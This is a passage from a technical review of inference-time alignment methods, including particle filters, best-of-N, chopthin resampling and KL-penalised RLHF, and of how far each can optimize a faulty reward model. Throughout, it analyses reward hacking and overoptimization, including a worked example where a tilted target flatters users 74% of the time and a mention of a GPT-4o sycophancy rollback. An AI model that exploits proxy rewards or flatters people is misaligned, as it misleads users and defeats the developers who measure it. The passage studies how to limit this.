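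All the methods in the table except greedy decoding had a budget of 32 responses per problem. Self-consistency takes a majority vote, and weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of responses that reach the same answer. Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring prefixes at each step, and DVTS runs several such searches in separate parts of the tree. Each cell gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved, then the number solved out of 30 harder problems from the 2024 AIME.

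| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 54.4 / 1 | 70.0 / 3 | 79.6 / 5 |
| Self-consistency | 61.0 / 2 | 79.6 / 6 | 84.0 / 4 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8 / 1 | 81.8 / 4 | 82.6 / 5 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2 / 2 | 82.6 / 4 | 83.0 / 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2 / 5 | 83.0 / 4 | 86.9 / 7 |
| DVTS | 76.6 / 4 | 82.8 / 5 | 84.6 / 6 |
| Particle filter | 79.3 / 6 | 84.6 / 7 | 87.7 / 10 |

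The particle filter came first in every column. It beat best-of-N by a substantial margin, especially with the weakest model, but with the largest model it beat beam search by 0.8 points on MATH500, or four problems. Puri and colleagues report that the filter needs 4 to 16 times less computation than DVTS to reach the same accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, DVTS needed a budget of 128 to match the filter at a budget of 8. Outside mathematics, the filter beat best-of-N by 84.2% to 80.9% on chemistry questions and by 70.3% to 68.0% on financial ones, though the financial set had only 150 questions.

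They attribute the particle filter's advantage over beam search to beam search's early pruning. In one example, the PRM scored the first step of a correct solution below that of an incorrect one, so beam search would have dropped the correct solution permanently. A particle filter would probably have kept some copies of it. In their view, beam search is sensitive to local errors in the scores because it looks for the single highest-scoring response, while sampling smooths these errors out.

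They also state a theorem that the weighted share of correct particles equals, on average, the accuracy of the target distribution. This can't hold for every N. With one particle, the filter returns an ordinary response from the base model, so it has the base model's accuracy. As Zhao and colleagues note, estimates that scale the weights to sum to one are biased. The bias shrinks as N grows.

### Does sampling protect against reward hacking?

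Sampling protects against scores that are wrong early and right later. Suppose two of four prefixes are on the right track but score 0.4, and the other two are wrong but score 0.6. A beam search that keeps two prefixes drops both of the right ones, while a particle filter loses both 13% of the time. If right prefixes score 1 at the next step and wrong ones score 0.1, each right prefix gets 15 times the weight of a wrong one. Across all runs, a particle drawn by weight is right 79% of the time.

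The protection is weaker if the early scores are far apart, because the filter then keeps mostly the highest-scoring partial responses, much as a search does. Giannone and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Puri and colleagues', found that the same PRM is overconfident about partial solutions. In their eight comparisons with beam search on mathematics benchmarks, particle filtering won four, lost three and tied one. Each benchmark had 128 problems, and two of the losses were by a single problem.

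Their remedy flattens the resampling probabilities during the first half of generation whenever the ESS is at most N/2. At step t of T, it divides the scores by a temperature of (N/ESS) × (1 − t/T). If the ESS stays at a quarter of N, the temperature starts at 4 and falls to 2 by the halfway point. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 19.8% to 25.1%, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 21.6% to 21.0%. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy helps with overconfidence but not with a reward signal that is consistently wrong.

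None of these comparisons tests whether sampling protects against a faulty final score. Puri and colleagues used the reward model to choose the particle filter's final answer, as in best-of-N. If the reward model had overrated a certain kind of wrong answer, the last step would have selected that kind from the remaining particles. Sampling at a moderate β and returning a random particle is safer, but only because it optimizes the proxy less strongly.

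Adding particles can even lower the true reward, just as the repairs to guided decoding can. In the two-step example with correctly scored openings and an overrated ending for B, guided decoding had a mean true reward of 0.53. With the same proposal and a final particle drawn by weight, four particles lower it to 0.41, and very many lower it to about 0.35, the same as with the repairs. The overrated ending gives particles that began with B 4.5 times the weight of those that began with A at the second step.

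A method that builds on its own selections can compound errors in the reward model. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies a method that keeps high-scoring answers in the prompt while the model writes more. If the reward model has a bias, answers that exploit it stay in the prompt and make later answers more likely to exploit it too. A particle filter has a similar feedback loop within a single response, because every later step of a copied particle builds on the text whose high score led to the copying.

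## Weight collapse and the number of particles needed

A particle filter matches its target only in the limit of many particles, and generating each particle takes about as much compute as generating a full response. With too few particles, the weights collapse, meaning that one or a few particles carry nearly all the weight. The number needed depends mainly on how far the target is from the base model.

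### The exp(KL) rule

The simplest case is importance sampling, which draws N complete responses from the base model and weights them. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the base model. This KL is the average log importance weight over responses from the target, so a typical target response is about exp(KL) times rarer under the base model than under the target, and finding one takes about that many draws.

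Fewer samples fail because they can miss the responses that are typical of the target. The importance weight averages 1 over base responses, so at most a fraction 1/a of them have a weight above a. Suppose the KL is 20 nats and an operator draws exp(10) responses, about 22,000. The chance that any of them has a weight above exp(15) is at most exp(10)/exp(15), or 0.7%. If nearly all target responses have weights above exp(15), the sample almost certainly contains none of those responses, and no rule for choosing among the 22,000 can recover them. The normalized weights still sum to one, so the weighted sample looks complete even though it represents a different distribution.

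With N = exp(KL + t) samples, the average error in estimating the share of target responses that have some property is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P,

where P is the probability that a target response has a log-weight above KL + t/2. This bound is loose. Even with P = 0, an error of 0.1 requires 10,000 times exp(KL) samples. The rule is best read as an order of magnitude.

The switch from failure to success is sharp on a logarithmic scale. If the log-weights of target responses typically vary by s around their average, the switch happens between about exp(KL − s) and exp(KL + s) samples. In the earlier example, the base model gets each of 50 steps right two times in three. Every correct answer has the same weight, so s is zero. The KL is 20.3 nats and the rule gives 640 million samples, which is also the average number of attempts per correct answer.

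In a less extreme example, each step has two equally likely options, and the target gives the better one a probability of 75%, independently of the other steps.

| Steps T | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | 1 + chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4 | 9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 690 | 70,000 |
| 200 | 26.2 | 230 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The KL grows in proportion to T, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with T. The spread s grows only in proportion to √T. It is about half the KL at 50 steps and a quarter at 200, so the rule becomes relatively more precise for longer responses.

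The last column shows the sample size suggested by the variance of the weights. It is much larger because a few enormous weights dominate the variance, even though a sample of ordinary size almost never includes them. The KL is usually the better guide for estimating the share of target responses with some property. But estimating the average weight of target responses takes about as many samples as the chi-squared divergence, as Sanz-Alonso (2016) showed in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*.

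### Testing the rule on a language model

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. The test used 21 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a rare behaviour that a text search can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The target was the model's distribution restricted to responses with the behaviour. The researchers measured the true frequencies of the behaviours by generating 50 million responses to each prompt. These frequencies ranged from one response in ten to one in 100,000.

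They then built thousands of samplers that showed the behaviours more often, through fine-tuning, special prompts or changes to the model's internal activations. From 960 draws of each sampler, they estimated how often the original model shows the behaviour, weighting each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampler. Since only a fraction of a sampler's responses show the behaviour, the rule calls for

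exp(KL of the target from the sampler's responses with the behaviour) / (share of responses with the behaviour)

draws. Of 4,968 samplers, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 draws by this formula, and their median estimate was only 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the frequency, and the error grew with the number of draws they needed. Underestimates are what the theory predicts, because a sample that is too small misses the responses with the largest weights.

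The responses were at most 50 tokens long, and the samplers did no resampling, so this tests importance sampling rather than particle filters. Even the most accurate method, which fine-tuned the model on examples of the behaviour, was off by a factor of about four on average at its largest budget. Xun and colleagues also tested the contrastive twists of Zhao and colleagues as a sampler without resampling. At larger budgets, the fine-tuned model got closer to the target than this sampler did with the same number of model calls.

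### Reading the effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is tied to the chi-squared divergence. As Sanz-Alonso notes,

ESS = N / (1 + chi-squared divergence of the weights from equal weights).

As N grows, ESS/N approaches 1/(1 + chi-squared), where chi-squared here is the divergence of the target from the base model. If the log-weights of base responses are normal with variance σ², the KL divergence of the target from the base model is σ²/2 and 1 + chi-squared is exp(σ²), so ESS/N approaches exp(−σ²). At a variance of 4, the target is only 2 nats from the base model, but the ESS is about 2% of N.

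Sanz-Alonso suggests a second version of the effective sample size (ESS) for cases where the chi-squared divergence is infinite. This version is N divided by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights, and it is less sensitive to a single large weight. For the four particles with weights 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, it is 3.4, while the usual ESS is 3.1.

A low ESS is a reliable warning, but a high one proves little because it describes only the responses in the sample. In the business-plan example at β = 0.25, the target puts 74% of its probability on flattery, and the true ESS/N is 3.7%. Yet 82% of ten-response samples contain no flattery. If such a sample has six vague answers and four critiques, its ESS is 4.2, or 42% of N, which seems adequate. Replacing one critique with flattery would lower the ESS to 1.1, even though the sample would then include the kind of response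 that has most of the target's probability. For the same reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging importance sampling by a variance estimated from the same sample.

The ESS also can't measure how severe a collapse is, because it is never below 1, however distant the target is. With 16 particles, that minimum is about 6% of N.

### What resampling cures

Statisticians studied weight collapse in weather forecasting, where a filter has to track many variables. In *Curse-of-Dimensionality Revisited* (2008), Bengtsson, Bickel and Li proved that the largest normalized weight tends to 1 as the number of variables grows, unless the number of particles grows extremely fast. In *Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering* (2008), Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues found that a simple problem with 200 independent variables would take at least 10¹¹ particles. The number of particles needed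 depends on the variance of the log-weights rather than on the number of variables as such.

The weights collapse because the largest log-weights are far apart. If the N log-weights are normal with standard deviation σ, the largest exceeds the second largest by roughly σ/√(2 log N) on average. For σ = 10 and N = 1,000, this gap is 2.7 nats, so the top particle has about 15 times the weight of the second. With a million particles, the gap is still 1.9 nats.

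These results concern a single weighting step. Resampling helps when it can split one large correction into many small ones. In the example with two options per step, an exact value function gives each particle a weight of 1.5 or 0.5 at every step, so the ESS is about 80% of N in each round. With T = 50, N = 100 and resampling after every step, the estimate of the constant Z has a standard deviation equal to 36% of the true value. Without resampling, matching that accuracy would take about 530,000 samples.

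Resampling helps only if the intermediate scores are informative. If a scorer gives every unfinished response the same score, the whole correction happens at the last step, and the weights collapse there as they would have without resampling. More generally, the filter needs enough particles for its hardest step, and that number depends on how accurate the intermediate scores are.

### How far N particles can move the output

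The number of particles also limits how far a method can move from the base model, and therefore how strongly it can optimize the proxy reward. Best-of-N, soft best-of-N and importance sampling all draw N independent responses from the base model and return one of them. Any such method can return y only if y is among the draws, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does. The KL divergence of its output from the base model is therefore at most log N, whatever the scores and β.

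A particle filter has a much higher ceiling because it selects repeatedly. Suppose it uses the base model as its proposal and resamples after every step but the last. To bound the probability of a response y, follow the expected number of particles whose text so far matches y:

1. The filter starts with N particles at the prompt, all of which match.
2. Extending the particles multiplies the expected number of matches by the base model's probability of y's next step.
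3. Resampling can at best fill all N places with copies of a matching particle, so it multiplies the expected number by at most N.

After T extensions and T − 1 rounds of resampling, the expected number of particles holding y is at most N^T · p(y). The probability of returning y can't exceed this expected number, so the KL divergence from p is at most T·log N.

| N | One selection at the end (nats, at most) | Selection at each of 50 steps (nats, at most) |
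| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.4 | 69 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 139 |
| 64 | 4.2 | 208 |

A filter's KL can stay far below these upper bounds. If all prefixes get equal scores and the final rewards are also equal, the output is a sample from the base model and the KL is zero. If the scores are accurate and N is large, the output follows the target, which is 6.5 nats from the base model in the example with two options per step. The KL is largest when the weights are so uneven that copies of the top particle replace all the others in every round. The filter then becomes blockwise best-of-N, which can reach 92 nats for N = 16 and 50 steps.

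An experiment that compares best-of-16 with a 16-particle filter therefore matches the number of responses generated, but not how strongly each method optimizes against the reward model. Suppose that one kind of overrated response begins with five unusual steps in a row, each of which the base model takes 10% of the time. Such responses make up one in 100,000 of the base model's output, so best-of-16 finds one at most 0.016% of the time. Suppose also that the scorer overrates each unusual step so strongly that resampling keeps only copies of the particles that took it. At least one of the 16 particles takes the next unusual step 81% of the time, so the filter completes all five 36% of the time.

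The guarantee for best-of-N doesn't carry over either. Huang and colleagues' bound of ε√N on the average error of the selected responses requires that no response become more than N times as likely. Replacing N with N^T in the same argument gives a bound of ε·N^(T/2). For 16 particles and 50 steps, this is about 10³⁰ times ε, which is too large to be useful.

### Collapse changes what β controls

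When one particle carries nearly all the final weight, sampling by weight returns it almost every time. If the weights come from the final reward, that particle is the highest-scoring one, so the method has become best-of-N. Lowering β further then makes no difference, because the top particle is already drawn almost every time. An operator who set β to keep the output near the base model may find that N controls the strength of selection instead.

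If the reward model is faulty, failing to sample the target can help, as it did for soft best-of-10 in the business-plan example. Without resampling, N = 16 keeps the output within 2.8 nats of the base model even if the target is 20 nats away. An operator who notices the low ESS and adds particles would remove this protection. Operators should therefore run the earlier test, grading outputs as N increases, before trying to repair the collapse.

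Using few particles protects less against overoptimization when the filter resamples, because the filter can still move far from the base model over many steps. The scores for unfinished text limit how much it can exploit errors in the reward. If those scores don't predict which openings lead to overrated endings, the filter is little more likely than best-of-N to find those endings.

### Losing ancestors

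Because resampling replaces some partial responses with copies of others, diversity can disappear while the ESS stays high. Immediately after ordinary resampling, all weights are equal and the ESS is N, even if all the particles are copies of one. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts how many of the original particles still have descendants.

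Chance alone can reduce this number quickly. With 16 equally weighted particles and independent draws, one round of resampling eliminates about 36% of them. After about 30 rounds on average, all 16 descend from a single ancestor, so they share the same opening and the filter can no longer revise it. Systematic resampling avoids this loss when the weights are equal, because it copies each particle exactly once.

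Systematic resampling can't avoid losing particles to low scores. A particle whose share of the weight, w, is below 1/N disappears with probability 1 − Nw. Early scores are a poor basis for deciding which particles to keep. Giannone and colleagues found that their process reward model was overconfident on 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 mathematics problems when they compared its scores with how often the language model went on to reach the correct answer. The damage comes from large score differences between particles at a stage when little distinguishes them, because scores that were all too high by the same amount would leave the resampling probabilities unchanged.

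Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, measured the loss of diversity directly in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and it earned a third of a point for each correct letter. For a given number of particles, more frequent resampling raised the reward but lowered the number of distinct 4-grams (four-token sequences) in the final set of stories. They concluded that a run with N particles reliably yields one good response, or at most a few, so all the compute used in the run should count towards that response.

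Their own method avoids copying. At each step, it redraws the continuation until it accepts one, and it is more likely to accept continuations with a higher predicted reward. A learned baseline for each partial response keeps it from rejecting almost every draw. At β = 0.1, it achieved an average reward of 0.92 with 1.6 times the computation of a single response, while best-of-2 achieved 0.89. It also matched the target's distribution of rewards more closely than the particle filter did at every N they tested. The reward was an exact check of the letters, so none of the methods could gain by exploiting errors in it.

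### Tempering and look-ahead

Tempering is a simple way to keep more ancestors. It reduces the influence of early scores by replacing the score V̂ with V̂^γ, where γ rises from near 0 to 1 by the last step. For the four particles with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, γ = 0.5 raises the ESS from 3.1 to 3.7 and lowers the chance that systematic resampling drops the weakest particle from 60% to 34%. The final target stays the same if each weight is the ratio of the new tempered score to the old one. However, tempering only postpones the correction, so if the early scores were right, the filter spends computation on poor responses and faces more uneven weights later.

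Entropic Particle Filtering, the remedy from Giannone and colleagues described earlier, tempers only when the ESS is low. On sets of 128 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.2% to 66.4% on MATH500 and from 22.7% to 25.0% on the harder DeepMath. With a 7-billion-parameter model, no result on the four benchmarks changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

Giannone and colleagues list as a limitation that the advantage of annealing shrinks as the number of particles, N, grows. But with the smaller model on the 2024 AIME, annealing halved accuracy from 6% to 3% at N = 2 and N = 4, and doubled it from 10% to 20% at N = 16. Their headline gain of up to 50% is in task reward, not accuracy. The row of accuracies behind the 25.1% average for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 AIME is identical, at all five values of N, to the row for a different model on the 2024 AIME, so one of the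 two may be a copying error.

They also report that runs with a higher ESS solved more problems, comparing the plain filter with two versions of their own. But flattening the weights automatically raises the ESS. At a high enough temperature, the ESS would equal N and the reward model would have no effect on the filter. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that more even weights caused the improvement.

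Their second technique, look-ahead modulation, generates one more step for each particle, scores the result, multiplies the particle's weight by that score, and discards the extra step after resampling. On the 2025 AIME with Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy was 18.6% for the plain filter, 20.8% with annealing and 23.0% with both techniques. On the 2024 AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eight particles with look-ahead performed about as well as 32 without it. The look-ahead is active in only 10–12% of steps, according to Giannone and colleagues' slides, so it adds little computation. The older statistical method it is based on later divides the look-ahead factor out of the weights to preserve the target. Giannone and colleagues' pseudocode omits this division, so the technique is a search heuristic.

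### Chopthin resampling

The chopthin rule, which Gandy and Lau introduced in 2016, lets particles keep unequal weights and only limits how unequal they can be. Ahmadi and colleagues applied it to language models. The rule computes a threshold a from the current weights and treats each particle according to its weight w:

- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a and gets weight a.
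- If w is between a and ηa/2, the particle stays as it is.
- If w is above ηa/2, the rule splits the particle into copies that share its weight.

The operator chooses η, the maximum ratio between the largest and smallest weights after resampling. The rule sets *a* so that the expected number of particles is N, and a small adjustment makes the number exactly N. With η = 5.83, the ESS after resampling is at least about N/2 for large N, and at least 13.2 for N = 32.

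For the four particles with weights 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, chopthin's threshold is 0.127. It keeps all four particles 79% of the time, and otherwise drops the weakest and splits the strongest in two. Systematic resampling would always drop one of the two weakest. Chopthin preserves each particle's weight on average, so the filter's target distribution stays the same.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the rule with 32 particles, using three open models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Their target was the base distribution squared, which makes likely responses more likely, and they used no reward model. In 13 of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, chopthin increased the share of problems for which at least one particle reached a correct answer. On MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it left an average of 15.2 distinct solutions, compared with 13.0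 under systematic resampling.

More diversity alone did not produce better answers. When the filter returned a particle drawn by weight, chopthin beat systematic resampling in seven combinations, tied in two and lost in six. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a vote among the final answers that counted identical solutions once. The vote did at least as well as drawing by weight in 28 of 30 comparisons. In a filter guided by a reward model, such a vote would also avoid selecting for the proxy reward again at the end, although the scores would still have influenced which answers survived.

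## Deciding between steering at generation time and training with RLHF

Reward-tilted sampling and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same tilted target π, so an error in the reward model harms both. In the business-plan example at β = 0.25, a perfect sampler and a perfectly trained model would both flatter people 74% of the time.

Real methods miss this target in different ways. They also differ in cost and in how easily an operator can undo the result.

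### Cost and reversibility

Training takes a large amount of computation once, while steering adds computation to every response. Suppose an RLHF run takes as much computation as generating ten million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per request, so it uses more computation than the RLHF run after about 670,000 requests. Scoring the candidates lowers that number, and repeating the RLHF run to find a good β raises it.

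With steering, an operator can change N or β for a single prompt, or switch the reward model off, whereas training changes the model for every prompt. When OpenAI's GPT-4o update turned out to flatter people, the company had to roll all of it back. Training also ties a reward to one set of weights, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that developers must repeat the run for every model, reward and version.

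An operator who keeps the base model can still adjust β after training. If training has reached the tilted target for some β, the ratio π(y)/p(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Multiplying p(y) by that ratio raised to the power β/β′, then normalizing, gives the target for β′ with no further calls to the reward model. In the business-plan example, this would take a model trained at β = 0.25 back to β = 0.5 and raise the true reward from 0.26 to 0.62. With language models, the operator can only approximate this correction by applying it one token at a time. *DeRaDiff* extends this kind of adjustment to image models.

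### Reach and unfamiliar responses

Training can move a model much further than selection can. The output of best-of-N stays within log N nats of the base model and that of a particle filter within T·log N, but RLHF has no such limit. This matters when good responses are very rare. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies particle filters for image models, which start from random noise. If only a fraction ε of starting points lead to high-reward images and the reward gap is large, the ideal distribution of starting points is at least on the order of log(1/ε) nats from the random one. By the exp(KL) rule, the filter then needs on the order of 1/ε particles. RLHF can reach such responses in stages, provided each stage scores higher than the last.

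Moving in stages also lets training exploit errors that selection would rarely reach. In the business-plan example, the base model flatters people 2% of the time, so only 8% of best-of-4 batches contain any flattery, and that rate stays the same however long the service runs. In RLHF, one high score for flattery makes flattery more common in the next batch, and probably on other prompts too.

RLHF therefore produces responses less like the reward model's training data than best-of-N does. Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the base model or a similar one. Best-of-N samples every candidate from the base model, although the one it selects may be unusual. After RLHF has moved the model to a KL divergence of 50 nats from the base model, a typical response is about e⁵⁰ times less likely under the base model than under the trained one, so the reward model's training data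 probably included nothing like it. Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent this.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It aims at the same tilted target but controls the distance less reliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the fixed dataset. The DPO loss restrains changes only on responses in the dataset, so as the model moves away, probability can shift to unlabelled responses. In a test with four possible responses, the loss's restraining term pushed the model in nearly the same direction as a true KL penalty when β was large, but the two could point in opposite directions when β was small.

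### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far one can optimize a language model against a proxy reward before the true reward falls. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

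They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-N and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. With d = √KL, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the one in the tilted target.

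The first curve is α√KL − β·KL. Its first term matches the theory for normally distributed rewards with independent noise, where gains grow like √KL. Its second term is a loss proportional to KL. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this loss to responses unlike the proxy's training data, and found that β shrank smoothly as proxies got larger. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β.

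They chose both formulas for their fit to the data, without a theory that predicted them. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light training. They settled on the first using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Measuring each KL relative to its value at the peak removes the constants:

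| KL relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-N, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Best-of-N is less fragile than it looks here, because its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. If the peak is at N = 100, the curve still has 92% of the peak gain at N = 1,000 and 56% at N = 60,000, and it returns to the base level only at about 5 million. In the earlier example with one overrated response in a thousand, the true reward fell much faster, from 1.51 at N = 100 to 0.21 at N = 1,000. The measured curves are smoother, which suggests that real proxies have errors of many different frequencies.

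Answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show a problem that the average scores don't reveal. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, so even the "gold" reward is a proxy. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models and does not capture errors they share.

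The language model's size mattered less than the proxy's. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Runs with a KL penalty stopped at some KL from the starting model, where their gold reward was about the same as that of an unpenalized run passing through the same KL. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL, as the theory of the tilted target would suggest, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

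If it holds, an operator can train without worrying much about the exact penalty, as long as someone grades the outputs of intermediate checkpoints and keeps the best one. This is difficult when the fault is subtle, as with flattery, because graders may like it too.

Fresh labels are another way to extend the safe range. Gao and colleagues applied their fitted curve to RLHF in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round covers a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

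d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

This moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the best gain, which is too large an improvement to trust as an extrapolation. The formula assumes that distances add across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become short.

### Why KL does not compare methods fairly

Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence from the base model than best-of-N did, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it through overoptimization. Best-of-N chooses among the base model's responses, while each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy produced by the previous update. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

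Much of PPO's large KL may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose training adds an average of 0.05 nats per token through changes that don't affect quality, such as favouring "but" over "however". Over 200 tokens this adds up to 10 nats, as much as best-of-60,000 sampling. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal. For any given KL, no distribution has a higher mean proxy reward than the tilted target, so the large KL also means that PPO ended up far from this target, which samplers aim for too.

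KL can be a poor guide to overoptimization even within one training method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and trained Pythia language models of several sizes. KL rose steadily in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but the model with 2.8 billion overoptimized severely at a similar KL. Gao and colleagues had found more regular behaviour, but they compared only two sizes of language model.

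Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-N. So reinforcement learning may still give the better final model, even though it uses more nats of KL divergence.

Two methods with the same mean proxy reward can still differ in true reward. In the 1-in-1,000 example, best-of-100 has a mean proxy reward of 4.0 and a true reward of 1.5. An exponential tilt with the same mean proxy reward has a true reward of only 0.2, because more of its proxy reward comes from overrated responses. The two curves in the experiment were similar because of the particular errors those proxies made, and they could differ with another reward model.

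### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no clean scaling law for the effect of data size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K). Under this scaling law, the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

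The deliberately simple model assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The base model's choice of response does not depend on the rewards. The proof gives two bounds on the gain.

1. **The budget.** Under the base model, the reward of the chosen response is normal with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality says that a distribution K nats away can raise the mean by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every t > 0. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
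2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing in the data distinguishes any other response from an average one. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The best of m normal draws lies at most σ√(2·log m) above the mean on average, which leads to a limit of σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits hold for any method, so the smaller one applies. Aouad and colleagues show that a method can come close by using all the comparisons on about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. This ranks the responses completely, and choosing the best suitable one gives a gain of roughly σ√(2·log(p√(2M))) if the budget allows it. Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when M is large.

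Collecting more comparisons raises the ceiling only slowly. With p = 1, where every comparison helps with every prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 4.2σ to 5.2σ, or about 24%. With p = 0.01, the same increase raises it from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. With 3,000 comparisons, raising p from 0.01 to 1 therefore has the same effect as collecting 100 times as many comparisons.

To test the law, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which they implemented by reweighting the same responses. They did not train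 a language model against any proxy, so the results are not direct evidence about RLHF.

With noiseless labels, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak. With labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed a third of them, it explained about 95% to 96%. The curve clearly fits better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(log M) 99.2%, and with noisy labels log M did slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better.

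The budget part of the law was not tested in the same way, and it does not fit well with the data part. Best-of-8,192 has a budget of about 8 nats. If p = 1, the budget would set a tighter upper limit than the data for every proxy trained on more than about 1,500 comparisons, and the two limits alone would give no reason to expect the peak to keep rising with M. The data limit would stay tighter up to 300,000 comparisons only if p were below about 0.5%.

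Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM) and warn that exceeding it risks overoptimization. Their theorems support the budget better than the warning. To prove that the gain is achievable, they set the proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Any method that relies only on the data then has the same mean true reward as mean proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the mean true reward. The theory explains why gains level off, but true reward would fall only if the proxy were wrong in some systematic way.

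The experiment does show downturns. Aouad and colleagues plot best-of-N curves for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they fit their law to the height of each peak and give no formula for the N at which it occurs. An operator who knows M can estimate how much more data would help but still has to grade responses to find the right N.

### Fine-tuning against a particle filter on images

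The closest comparison between training and particle filtering comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) treats partly denoised images as particles. Its filter uses the reward gradient to guide each step and gives less weight to early reward scores.

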